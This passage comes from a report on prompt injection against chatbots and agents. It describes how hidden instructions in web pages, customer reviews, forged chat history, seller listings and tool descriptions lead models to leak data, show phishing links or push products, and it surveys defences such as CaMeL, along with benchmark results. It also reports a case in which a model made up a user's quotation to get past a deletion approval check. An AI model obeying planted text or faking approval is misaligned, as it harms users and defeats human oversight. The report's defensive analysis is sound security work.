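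The researchers sent the agent directly to the hostile page, so the percentages don't account for the difficulty of getting that page into search results. However, they tried each version of the attack only once and did not adapt it to the model, which could make the percentages too low. Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who reaches many people. If an attack works 1 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 63 percent chance of obtaining at least one secret when 100 agents read the page.

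*Silent Egress* (2026) found a much higher rate with an agent that ran on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. The agent contacted the attacker's server in about 88 percent of 480 runs with instructions planted in different parts of a page. It never did so in 120 runs on harmless pages, so the planted text caused the requests. A larger Qwen 2.5 model leaked in only 5.2 percent of attempts in the test by Rall and colleagues, but much of that gap could come from the attacks, since many of the 1,068 attack versions in that test worked on hardly any model.

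Newer models have replaced most of the models tested in both experiments, but similar leaks still occur in current products. *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, August 2026) reported that researchers had made Grok give away users' conversations and approximate location and had bypassed Gemini's safety controls. By then, according to Arntz, xAI had not acted on the researchers' June report, and Google had only partly fixed the problem.

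### ChatGPhish

An attacker can also use a chatbot's answer for phishing, which means posing as somebody trustworthy to get people to reveal passwords or open harmful links. The attacker needs only a chatbot that reads untrusted text and shows working links or images in its answers. The chatbot does not need to hold any private data, so disconnecting a mailbox would not prevent the attack.

*ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso on 29 May 2026, demonstrates this with ChatGPT. The researchers put instructions on a GitHub project page that a summary should follow a set format and end with an account notice. They then opened the page in Firefox and used a menu option to have ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary of the project, followed by a warning that somebody had added a new device to the user's account and a link to click.

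The warning appeared in ChatGPT's usual formatting, with nothing to show that the link came from the page. ChatGPT's website converts links and images written in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, into live ones. Permiso got the same result with its own ordinary web page. Permiso stresses that the flaw is not in Firefox, which only passes the page's text to ChatGPT.

In a second version, the answer contained a QR code instead of the link. Someone who scans it moves from the computer to a phone, away from protections such as a password manager that recognises a false address. A third version loaded an image from a server the researchers were monitoring, which revealed the reader's internet address, the browser type and the time of ChatGPT's answer.

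This third version leaks much less than EchoLeak did. The researchers fixed the image's address in advance, so it contained nothing from the user's conversation or files. Loading the image reveals about as much as any website's owner can learn about a visitor. That information is more useful to an attacker who has only added text to somebody else's site, because the image may be the only sign that a particular person has read the text.

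Permiso's demonstrations show that ChatGPT could display the fake warning, but Permiso published no success rate and did not test how many people would follow the link. Permiso had found a similar weakness in Microsoft Copilot's email summaries in March, according to The Hacker News (2026). An attacker has more places to plant the text in the ChatGPT version, because a person can ask for a summary of any page without having received a suspicious message.

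Permiso first reported the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty programme on 29 April. OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce the problem from the details provided. Permiso sent fuller instructions and screenshots on 1 May. OpenAI first classed that report as not applicable and later as a duplicate. The duplicate classification suggests that somebody else had found the flaw earlier, but it does not show whether OpenAI intended to fix it.

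OpenAI had not confirmed a fix when Permiso published its findings, and it appears not to have announced one since. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) notes that the attack does not compromise ChatGPT itself. A reader is harmed only by acting on what the answer displays, for instance by typing a password into the linked page. PointGuard AI's *Any Web Page Can Turn ChatGPT Into a Phisher* lists no confirmed mass abuse or financial harm, although the company sells protection against such attacks and so has reason to mention any.

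## Website chatbots and third-party tools

EchoLeak and ChatGPhish targeted products from Microsoft and OpenAI, which have staff to fix such flaws. Thousands of smaller organisations also run chatbots, usually by adding a ready-made plugin to a website. The plugin sends each visitor's question and text about the site to a model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 of these plugins in *When AI Meets the Web*.

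The researchers searched Common Crawl for traces of the plugins in websites' code. They found 10,417 sites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025, including sites run by local governments, universities and international airports. Some of the chatbots no longer worked, and when the researchers tried 200 of the sites by hand, they got answers on 125. They also installed each plugin on their own test site to see what it sent to the model.

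### Forged conversation history

A model must be given the earlier messages in a conversation each time it replies. The safe method is to store those messages on a server. Eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 sites, stored them in the visitor's browser instead, which sent them back with every new question. None checked whether the visitor had changed the messages.

A visitor could therefore rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies to make it look as if it had already agreed to a request. In seven of the eight plugins, the visitor could also add system messages, which normally contain the site owner's instructions and take priority over a user's messages.

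To measure the effect, the researchers placed the same hostile instructions in different kinds of message. In one test, the attacker tried to make a shop's chatbot write computer code, which would let strangers use the model at the shop's expense. In another, the attacker tried to make it post a malicious link in a Slack channel read by all the shop's staff. This table gives average success rates for five OpenAI models, with ten attempts on each.

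| Attacker's aim | Shop's system prompt | Forged system message | Forged chatbot reply | Ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free coding | Few limits | 98% | 52% | 0% |
| Free coding | Only tasks within its role | 62% | 22% | 0% |
| Free coding | Also forbids coding | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Link sent to staff | Few limits | 30% | 4% | 2% |
| Link sent to staff | Only tasks within its role | 40% | 34% | 0% |
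| Link sent to staff | Also forbids coding | 60% | 36% | 2% |

Stricter system prompts made free coding help much harder to get but did not protect the Slack tool. The apparent rise in successful Slack attacks may mean little, because one model switching from never obeying to always obeying moves the average by 20 points. Three Gemini models always posted the link when the request came in an ordinary user message, so forgery gave an attacker no extra advantage with those models. Kaya and colleagues put the overall advantage of forgery at three to eight times.

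They also tested 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. A plain request for the system prompt worked on 1 percent of them, and a forged message worked on about 55 percent. The plain request left out the attack's persuasive wording, so this comparison alone can't show how much the forgery contributed. But in the laboratory, where both messages used the same wording, the OpenAI models revealed their system prompts 58 percent of the time after a forged system message and 4 percent after an ordinary one.

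Most of the system prompts they obtained were close copies of public templates and contained no secrets. Forging a conversation also affects only what the attacker sees in their own browser, unless the chatbot can use tools. Chatbots with tools are becoming more common. In April 2025, two months after the most popular plugin introduced tools, 144 of its chatbots had them switched on. For 42 of these, site owners had built their own tools to do jobs such as tracking orders.

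Larger companies have made the same mistake. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the security firm Pen Test Partners had found flaws in the train operator Eurostar's chatbot. It also reported that the researchers said they had been told their actions could look like blackmail. According to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar's server properly checked only the newest message in a conversation. CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* lists three further weaknesses. Eurostar has since fixed the flaws.

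The blogger mldangelo objects that Pen Test Partners never reached another customer's data or made the chatbot take an unauthorised action. This is a fair point about severity, but the flaw would matter more if Eurostar let the chatbot change bookings.

### A review in the shop's voice

Unlike forgery, which requires the attacker to talk to the chatbot, a hostile customer review can affect other people's conversations. Fifteen of the 17 plugins offer tools that copy text from the owner's website for the chatbot to use, and these tools copied customers' reviews along with the shop's own descriptions.

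Kaya and colleagues built a test chatbot from 35 product pages of the water bottle company Nalgene and gave it a web search tool. They added a review to their private copy of one page. The review praised a bottle by name and then included an instruction for the chatbot to look up a rival brand, Hydro Flask, and show links to it.

The software cut the copied pages into overlapping passages of about 600 tokens, so the review could share a passage with Nalgene's own text. When a shopper asked about the bottle, the product name in the review helped the system find that passage. Some plugins add such passages to the end of the system prompt. The model then treats the reviewer's instruction as one of the shop's own, searches for Hydro Flask and gives the shopper links to a competitor.

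Across 11 models, this attack succeeded in 28 to 41 percent of attempts when the passage was in the system prompt, depending on the prompt and on whether tags marked off the passage. The range was 6 to 13 percent when the passage had the tool label, which model makers intend for such material. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the review in seven to nine of every ten attempts when it was in the system prompt, and in at most one of every ten when it had the tool label. Labels can therefore make a large difference, although Ye and colleagues found that models also infer a text's role from how it sounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro still obeyed in two to eight of every ten attempts when the passage had the tool label.

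To find out how many real shops were exposed, the researchers picked 100 that used the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 displayed reviews on their product pages. The researchers asked those shops' chatbots about particular customers' complaints, and 13 gave details from the reviews.

The 13 percent figure for e-commerce sites comes from this study and counts chatbots that an attacker could reach through a review. With a sample of 100, the true share among that plugin's shops could plausibly be from 8 to 21 percent, and shops with other plugins may differ. The researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions, and several refused to discuss customers, so they may have missed some chatbots that were exposed. They planted nothing on the live sites and did not report finding any hostile reviews there.

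A shop owner might not notice such an attack, because only two of the affected plugins showed the retrieved text in their control panels. The others showed the shopper's innocent question and the chatbot's strange answer, with nothing to connect them to the review.

### Who can fix what

Plugin makers can prevent forgery by keeping the conversation on a server, or by attaching a digital signature to each genuine message and rejecting any message that lacks one. They can also label retrieved text as tool output. Model makers can train their models to treat text with that label as untrusted, but the training helps much less if a plugin labels a review as a system message.

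Site owners can keep reviews out of the chatbot's material and switch off tools they don't need. Kaya and colleagues wrote a program, UGCBuster, that uses a language model to find the parts of a page written by customers. On 30 pages from ten shops, it found those parts with one false alarm and cost about 5 US cents a page. But if an owner removes every review, the chatbot can no longer tell shoppers what other customers thought.

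Tool suppliers can write stricter instructions for using their tools, which cut successful attacks by 40 to 75 percent in the researchers' tests. The conference's reviewers pointed out that nobody had tested the proposed defences against strong attackers who adapt. The Slack tool's supplier could have the software accept only one channel and a fixed list of topics, so that no wording in a review or a forged message could send a link to the whole staff.

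The researchers reported the forgery flaw to all eight plugin makers in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved conversations to its own servers and strengthened its standard system prompts. The second most popular plugin kept accepting altered messages because some customers' setups depend on editing them, but it began logging a warning. The paper reports no fix for forgery from the other six makers. In April 2025, the seven plugins without a fix were on about 5,700 sites.

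The researchers also told the two largest makers about the danger from reviews, but neither had acted before the paper came out. Forged system messages are easier to fix because no honest visitor needs to send them, whereas many shops want their chatbots to use information from reviews.

### Sellers that steer a personal assistant

Unlike a shop's chatbot, which naturally favours the shop, a personal assistant is supposed to favour its user, but it may rely on product descriptions written by sellers. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a seller could make such an assistant serve the seller's interests by adding instructions to the text about its product. In the test, the seller could not see the user's private information or change the listed facts about any product.

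In each test, GPT-5 acted as the assistant and could recommend one of three products. All three met the user's basic requirements, but the seller's product could be better than the other two, comparable to them or worse. A second model played the user and made the final choice. The researchers ran 144 such tests with each of six user models, in three simulated environments, once with neutral text and once with the seller's instructions.

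| Environment | Chose the seller's product, neutral text | Chose it, with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| PARE: the assistant works among the user's apps and notes | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL: the assistant first decides whether to step in | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim: the assistant draws on memories of the user | 27.0% | 60.6% |

The instructions told the assistant to keep the seller's product at the centre of its advice, connect the product to what it knew about the user, and offer help with the next step. In PARE, with GPT-5 in both roles, the first instruction alone raised the share choosing the product from 12 to 44 percent. Adding the second, which let the seller benefit from private information it never saw, raised the share to 80 percent, and all three together raised it to 88 percent.

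In one test, the user needed an API gateway, software that controls access to a web service. The seller's product, Rivo, took more work to set up than its two rivals and had poorer documentation. When given neutral text, GPT-5 recommended a rival, Talo, and advised against Rivo. When given the seller's instructions, it recommended Rivo, noting that it suited the user's small policy file and would avoid a problem the user had had with an earlier gateway. The simulated user accepted. Even if every reason was accurate, a fact-checker could have missed that the seller had chosen the recommendation.

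When the researchers replayed proposals whose settings did not match the user's needs, the simulated user rejected all of them. But the method could still succeed with a weaker product that met the requirements. With GPT-5 as the assistant, no simulated user chose the seller's product in these cases after neutral text, while between 12.5 and 89.6 percent did with the instructions, depending on the environment and the user model.

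Five other assistant models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, also steered the simulated user towards the seller's product in all three environments, with average increases of 27 to 33 points. In the experiment by Chen, Ren and colleagues, by contrast, hidden instructions in search results worked only 0.3 percent of the time. One possible reason for the difference is that the seller's instructions resembled routine guidance from the platform and asked for nothing that looked harmful.

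Wang and colleagues simulated all users with language models, which may accept a well-argued recommendation more readily than a person who is spending money. A smaller test with conversations of up to five exchanges gave weaker results. With GPT-5 as both assistant and user, the assistant supported the outside party's goal at some point in 92 percent of 25 conversations, up from 32 percent, but the simulated user's full agreement rose only from two conversations to six. When Gemini 3 Pro played the user, full agreement fell from one conversation to none.

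Tools can expose an assistant to the same problem. A shopping tool may return thousands of listings that its supplier didn't write, and one of them could contain instructions to the assistant from a seller. The supplier could remove such text or limit the tool's output to fixed fields, such as price and size. The assistant's maker can choose which tools to allow.

### How directories vet tools

Many outside tools connect to chatbots through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a model use software on someone else's server. The model reads the server's description of each tool to decide when to use it. Invariant Labs, a security company, warned of "tool poisoning", in which a supplier hides instructions in a description where the model would read them but the user would not.

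OpenAI began accepting outside apps for review in December 2025, according to its *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI's current *Plugin guidelines* require a tool's description to match what the tool does and prohibit it from telling the model to prefer the tool over others. Even a tool name such as "best" or "official" can break the rules. Suppliers must verify their identity and may not show advertisements or request the full conversation.

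Anthropic similarly rejects descriptions that promote products, contain hidden instructions or try to override the system prompt. It scans each submission automatically and, by default, lists it with a "Community" label. Some tools later get a slower review for the "Verified" label, in which people test that each function works. The label does not change how a tool runs.

These checks suit descriptions better than results. A reviewer can read a tool's description before approving it, but a shopping tool's results depend on what users ask and what sellers have written that day. OpenAI's rules prohibit suppliers from inserting unrelated content or redirecting the conversation. That would probably cover the instructions in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, but somebody would have to notice them in a result to enforce the rules.

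A tool can also change after approval. OpenAI picks up changes to a tool's server automatically, and eligible updates go live once they pass automated checks. Anthropic says it continually reviews listed software and may require suppliers to correct problems.

Developers can also connect tools from outside these directories. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that OX, a security company, surveyed 15,465 public MCP servers and found no vetting by the marketplaces that listed them. Some listings pointed to expired domains. If a stranger registers one of those domains, an assistant that still uses the listing could send its requests to the new owner and read whatever the owner sends back.

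## How developers defend chatbots that read untrusted text

Nobody can vet in advance the text that a tool or web search will return, so developers also build defences into the model and the software around it. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes a typical combination for Gemini. Google trains the model on attacks and uses classifiers to look for planted instructions. It also gives the model reminders, removes suspicious links, asks users for confirmation, and shows them security notices.

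Companies combine defences because each covers only part of the system. After reviewing 116 papers, Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a defence in one part cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, a filter on incoming web pages would miss an instruction that an earlier attack had saved in the assistant's memory.

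### Training the model to rank its instructions

How reliably a model ranks developer and user instructions above retrieved text depends on its training. Companies now teach this ranking largely through adversarial training. An automated attacker plants instructions in emails, web pages or tool results, and the model is rewarded for finishing the user's task without obeying them.

Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini this way on realistic scenarios in which the planted text was meant to extract sensitive information, and reported no significant loss of performance on normal tasks. To measure the newer model's improvement, the company used Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a program that writes many versions of an instruction, tries them on the model, discards the failures and develops the promising ones until one works. In an email test, the attack succeeded 99.8 percent of the time against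 Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 percent against Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek. Gemini 2.5 differed from its predecessor in other ways too, so adversarial training may not account for all of the improvement.

More recent models do much better. In an internal OpenAI test of instructions hidden in third-party content, reported in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23 percent of the attacks. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, resisted 99.79 percent, failing about one-eighteenth as often. But OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, the automated attacker it also uses in training, so Astra may do worse against attackers that use different methods. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also cautions that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

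Training adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer. Its main drawback is that the model may learn to ignore too much. A user who asks an assistant to follow the steps in a colleague's email wants it to act on retrieved text, and the model has to determine what that permission covers.

### Marking and screening retrieved text

Developers can also make it clearer to the model which text is data. The software may put a web page under the tool label, wrap it in tags, or insert a special character between all its words, which marks the whole page. Microsoft researchers call these methods spotlighting. The software must also stop the page from imitating the marks, since an attacker who can write a closing tag can make the rest of the page look as if it came from someone else.

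Marking untrusted text takes little effort and can help a lot, but the tool label only weakened the attack in a malicious product review.

A classifier checks retrieved text for instructions before the main model acts on it. Even an accurate classifier can produce far more false alarms than correct warnings, because few pages contain planted instructions. For example, a classifier might catch 90 percent of planted instructions and wrongly flag 0.5 percent of clean pages. If eight pages in a million contain instructions, the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found, a million pages would produce about seven correct warnings and 5,000 false ones. A company that blocked every flagged page would lose about 700 clean pages for each page it blocked that contained instructions. SearchInject, the spam-based filter, had a similar false alarm rate. A developer could block fewer clean pages by using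 the strictest setting only when the assistant has access to private data or powerful tools.

### Limiting what a misled model can do

Web addresses can carry private data out, so developers restrict which ones a chatbot may open or display. A list of approved domains stops the chatbot from sending data directly to an attacker's site, although the EchoLeak attack got around Microsoft's list by using a Microsoft service that was on it. A tighter rule lets the chatbot open only addresses that the user typed or a search returned, so it cannot add private data to the end of an address.

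Even this rule can leave a small gap. If the chatbot may follow links it finds on pages, an attacker could plant a page with ten links, one for each digit, and instruct the chatbot to open them in the order that spells out a numerical code. The website's owner could then read the code from the requests. Stricter rules also block useful work, such as filling in a web form or using a site that nobody has thought to approve.

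Asking the user to confirm is the usual safeguard for actions such as sending a message, buying something or deleting a file. OpenAI gives its models a written policy on when to pause and ask, and it measured the effect in simulated workplaces. This table gives the share of tests with a bad outcome.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
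|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made the tasks hard, so the table measures mistakes in general rather than injection alone. The policy helped most with purchases, where the user should obviously have a say. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks, perhaps because a leak can look like a routine step that needs no approval.

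A written policy also leaves the model to decide whether to ask for approval. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes a case from internal use in which a deletion required the user's explicit approval. Fable 5.1 passed the check by making up a quotation from the user. No attacker was involved, and Anthropic found this kind of workaround in less than 0.01 percent of the responses it monitored. Still, the case is a good reason to take approval through a button that the model cannot press.

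Confirming tool calls takes time, and people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading. Anthropic offers an "auto mode" in which a classifier judges each tool call instead. This brings back the problem of relying on a model's judgment, although an attack now has to get past two models.

### CaMeL

CaMeL is the best-known design that tries not to rely on a model's judgment. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, published it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). They assume that retrieved text will sometimes fool a model, and they limit what can happen when it does.

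The design uses two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs code one step at a time. The planner model reads the user's request but no retrieved text. The reader model extracts facts from retrieved text but cannot call tools.

In the researchers' example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain his address and the document's name. The request goes through these steps:

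1. The planner sees the request and a list of tools. It writes a short program: find the notes, have the reader extract an address and a document name, fetch the document, and email it to that address.
2. The interpreter fetches the notes. Suppose that somebody with access to them has added an order to forward the user's whole mailbox to an outsider.
3. The reader goes through the notes and returns an address and a name. It may be fooled by the order but cannot carry it out, since it has no tools and the program contains no step for forwarding a mailbox.
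4. The attacker's remaining option is to make the reader return the outsider's address instead of Bob's. But the interpreter keeps a record with every piece of data, which states where it came from and who may read it. The document's record lists the people who already have access.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a rule that a document may go only to people who are allowed to read it. Bob passes. The outsider does not, so the interpreter stops and asks the user.

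Fixing the plan in advance prevents the notes from adding a step, but the notes still supply the address, so only the permissions protect the user if that address is false.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which an assistant handles tasks such as email, travel booking and bank payments while some of the data it reads contains attacks. In the current version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with what they call provable security, and an undefended system completed 84 percent. CaMeL therefore completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks than the undefended system. The first version of the paper gave 67 percent for CaMeL, and people still quote that figure.

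Here, "provable" means only that the interpreter will not take an action its rules forbid, whatever an attacker writes. This guarantee assumes that the interpreter has no bugs and that its rules are sensible. If the rules let an assistant send any file to anyone, the guarantee does not prevent an attacker from stealing files. Information can also leak indirectly. If a program opens an outside web page only when a private file contains a certain word, the page's owner can infer from a visit that the file contains that word. The researchers added a stricter mode for such cases but do not claim to prevent every indirect leak.

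The design also works poorly when the next step depends on what the assistant reads. If a user says "do whatever my manager's email asks", the planner cannot write the program because it is not allowed to see the email. Web research is only partly possible. For the question about cancer drugs that target CCR8, the planner could write a program that extracts a drug's name from the first results and searches for it. But the planner could not revise the program after an unexpected finding, and much of a research assistant's usefulness comes from adapting to what it finds.

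### The newest results for Claude, GPT and Gemini

Few products have a guarantee like CaMeL's, so buyers depend on measured attack success rates. Gray Swan, a security testing company, runs competitions in which people attack AI agents, and it collects successful attacks into a benchmark covering coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. This table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

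| Model | Safeguards during the test | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Standard misuse filters, none specific to injection | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard misuse filters, none specific to injection | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards on | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Whatever the public service includes | 9.2% |

OpenAI reported the GPT figure, and Anthropic reported the rest, including the one for Gemini, a competitor's model. The two companies used different safeguards and slightly different sets of attacks (1,810 for OpenAI and 1,804 for Anthropic), so the table supports only a rough ranking. Progress within one company is easier to judge. OpenAI's rate fell from 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5 percent for Astra.

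Anthropic has since launched Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and Google has released Gemini 4. PromptArmor, a security company, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only one known to have recorded successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model is very resistant but not immune, though PromptArmor has a business interest in a benchmark that breaks every model.

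A fixed set of attacks becomes easier to resist as developers train against similar ones. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a tougher test in which an attacking model suggests an injection, the target returns a score for how close it came to working, and the attacking model tries again. Google then tests the finished injection on many conversations that the attacking model has not seen. Google says it uses strong attacks because "weak attacks do little to inform us".

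Anthropic's system card includes tests of this more demanding kind, most of which use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new ones. The browsing test used attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7. These are the results for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
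|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Operating a screen | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

The same model fails from 0.07 to 57 percent of the time, depending on the task and the attacker. A single rate is close to meaningless unless both are specified. Anthropic considers the stronger coding test too favorable to the attacker, because a real attacker would not know the exact task and would risk detection with every attempt. That is a reasonable objection to treating 57 percent as a forecast. But good results can also mislead. In February 2026, none of 200 attempts worked on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding test, according to VentureBeat. By September, the stronger attacker had succeeded at least once in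 each of the 40 coding scenarios with the newer Opus 5.

The zero success rate for browsing attacks warrants the same caution. It comes from 1,100 attempts with auto mode switched on. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of 0.27 percent would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. The attackers also did not revise their attacks to get past auto mode.

Most of Fable 5.1's coding failures occurred when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled the request. The system passes a request to Opus 4.8 when Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier flags it. In the stronger coding test, this happened to about 64 percent of requests, and every successful attack was on the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The classifier did not choose requests at random, so some of the difference may come from the requests themselves.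 But a safeguard against misuse seems to have made prompt injection easier, and Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact.

None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey, which covers work up to April 2026, tests an attack that enters an assistant's memory in one session and takes effect in a later one. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in 2023.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker rarely has to stop after one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

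1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of working, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is about 37 percent (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times), so the chance that at least one works is about 63 percent.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

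If developers make a model ten times less likely to fall for each attack, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This is a real obstacle for an attacker who writes every message by hand, but a minor one for an attacker who sends emails with a program.

The formula gives the wrong answer when attempts are not independent. Suppose one assistant in a hundred always obeys a certain planted page and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1 percent. An attacker who shows the page 100 times to one randomly chosen assistant still has only a 1 percent chance of success, because every attempt after the first repeats the same result. An attacker who reaches 100 different assistants, drawn at random from a large population like this, has the 63 percent chance that the formula predicts. The formula is therefore more accurate for a page that many people's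 assistants read than for repeated attempts on one person's assistant.

Anthropic's results show how large the error can be. In the first coding test, 9.26 percent of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. If every attempt had had that chance, a scenario would have had less than a one in a hundred million chance of withstanding all 200. But nine of the 40 scenarios did, because some were easy to attack and others were close to impossible. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 follow the same pattern. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, the first attempt worked 17.8 percent of the time. The formula predicts an 86 percent chance of success by the tenth attempt, but the rate had reached only 78.6 percent by the 200th.

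If an attacker learns from each failure, the next attempt is more likely to succeed, and the formula gives too low a figure. A company can reduce the attacker's chances by limiting the number of attempts, for instance by blocking a sender after the first few suspicious messages.

### Whether prompt injection can be solved

Writing about its Atlas browser in December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams and social engineering. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Willison (2025), is blunter: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

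The record so far supports them. Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences, and SecurityBrief reports that the standard defences Google DeepMind tried on Gemini also did worse against such attacks. Companies act as if the problem is permanent. Google, for instance, says it continually finds and catalogues new attacks and improves its defences in response.

People who favour designs like CaMeL can accept nearly all of this. They want the system to stay safe even when the model is fooled, so they don't need a model that nobody can fool. Operating systems work on the same principle. For example, a phone can deny an app access to the camera without determining whether the app is honest. David C's advice to concentrate on limiting what a misled model can do is closer to this position than his pessimism about a fix might suggest.

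People still disagree about how much of the work they want from an assistant can fit within such limits. On AgentDojo, the limits reduced performance by seven percentage points, a loss many companies would gladly accept to protect a payroll system. But those tasks are short and well defined. An assistant told to "sort out my inbox" must base some of its actions on what strangers have written, so the developer has to choose between interrupting the user constantly and trusting the model. Developers can already guarantee that an assistant won't cause specific harms, such as sending a confidential file to an outsider. But OpenAI and David C are probably right about open-ended assistants with broad permissions, at least for today's kind of language model.

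### False claims and the choice of sources

None of the defences described so far would have stopped Thomas Germain's hot dog ranking. Training, marking and classifiers guard against planted instructions, and Germain's page contained none. Confirmation and limits on addresses apply to actions, and the chatbot only had to answer a question. In CaMeL, the reader would have extracted Germain's name and the interpreter would have delivered it as planned. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that it does not protect against planted text that only makes a summary wrong.

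Only controls on sources deal with false claims directly. They also make injection harder, because an attacker has to get malicious text onto a site the chatbot will read.

Developers can pay for good material. OpenAI has signed licensing agreements with news publishers, including the Associated Press and Axel Springer, whose newsrooms correct their mistakes and have reputations to protect. However, these licences cover only what those publishers have written about, and the chatbot can still misread a good article, as ChatGPT did with the count of extreme weather events.

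Lists of approved domains work well for a narrow service. A hospital's chatbot could answer from a few dozen medical sites and lose little. A general search engine can't rely on such a list, because nobody can predict every site that might answer an unusual question. Blocklists allow wider searches but block only sites already known to be bad. Both kinds of list apply to whole sites, so they let through a stranger's review on a respectable shop's page. They also don't ensure that a page addresses the exact claim, which was the main difficulty in the experiment with PolitiFact's fact-checks.

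Citations give readers a chance to catch errors, provided that the cited page supports the answer, which was not always so in the broadcasters' test. They also conflict with one of the security measures, because ChatGPhish and EchoLeak both depended on the chatbot displaying outside links or images. Removing all links and images would make a chatbot safer from both attacks, but readers could no longer easily check its answers. A compromise would be to link only to pages the search tool returned, and to have ordinary software add those links instead of the model. Readers could then check the source without following an address that an attacker had written into the answer, although an attacker's own page could still be among the search results.

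## EU law applied to Grok on X and to ChatGPT search

Most of these defences are voluntary, but in the European Union the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services to look for certain harms and reduce them. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, is applying the law to Grok as part of the social network X, and to ChatGPT as a search engine. The Commission has not yet ruled on Grok, and OpenAI's new duties do not begin until January 2027, so it is too early to tell how well the law works for chatbots.

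### What the DSA requires

The DSA's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission designates each as either a very large online platform (VLOP), like X, or a very large online search engine (VLOSE), like Google Search. There are now 28 designated services, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

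Under Article 34, the company must "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks" arising from the design, functioning or use of its service and "related systems". The law lists four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including media pluralism
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being

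The company must repeat this assessment every year and before it launches a feature that would have a critical impact on its risks. Article 35 then requires it to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found, which can include testing and changing its algorithms.

Independent auditors examine the company's compliance each year, and regulators can demand data. Under Article 40, researchers vetted by regulators can request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers have a right to data already publicly accessible on the service. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

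MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* contrasts this with older EU law, under which a platform could largely wait for a complaint and then promptly remove the illegal content. Waiting for complaints would work badly for Grok because it posts so many replies.

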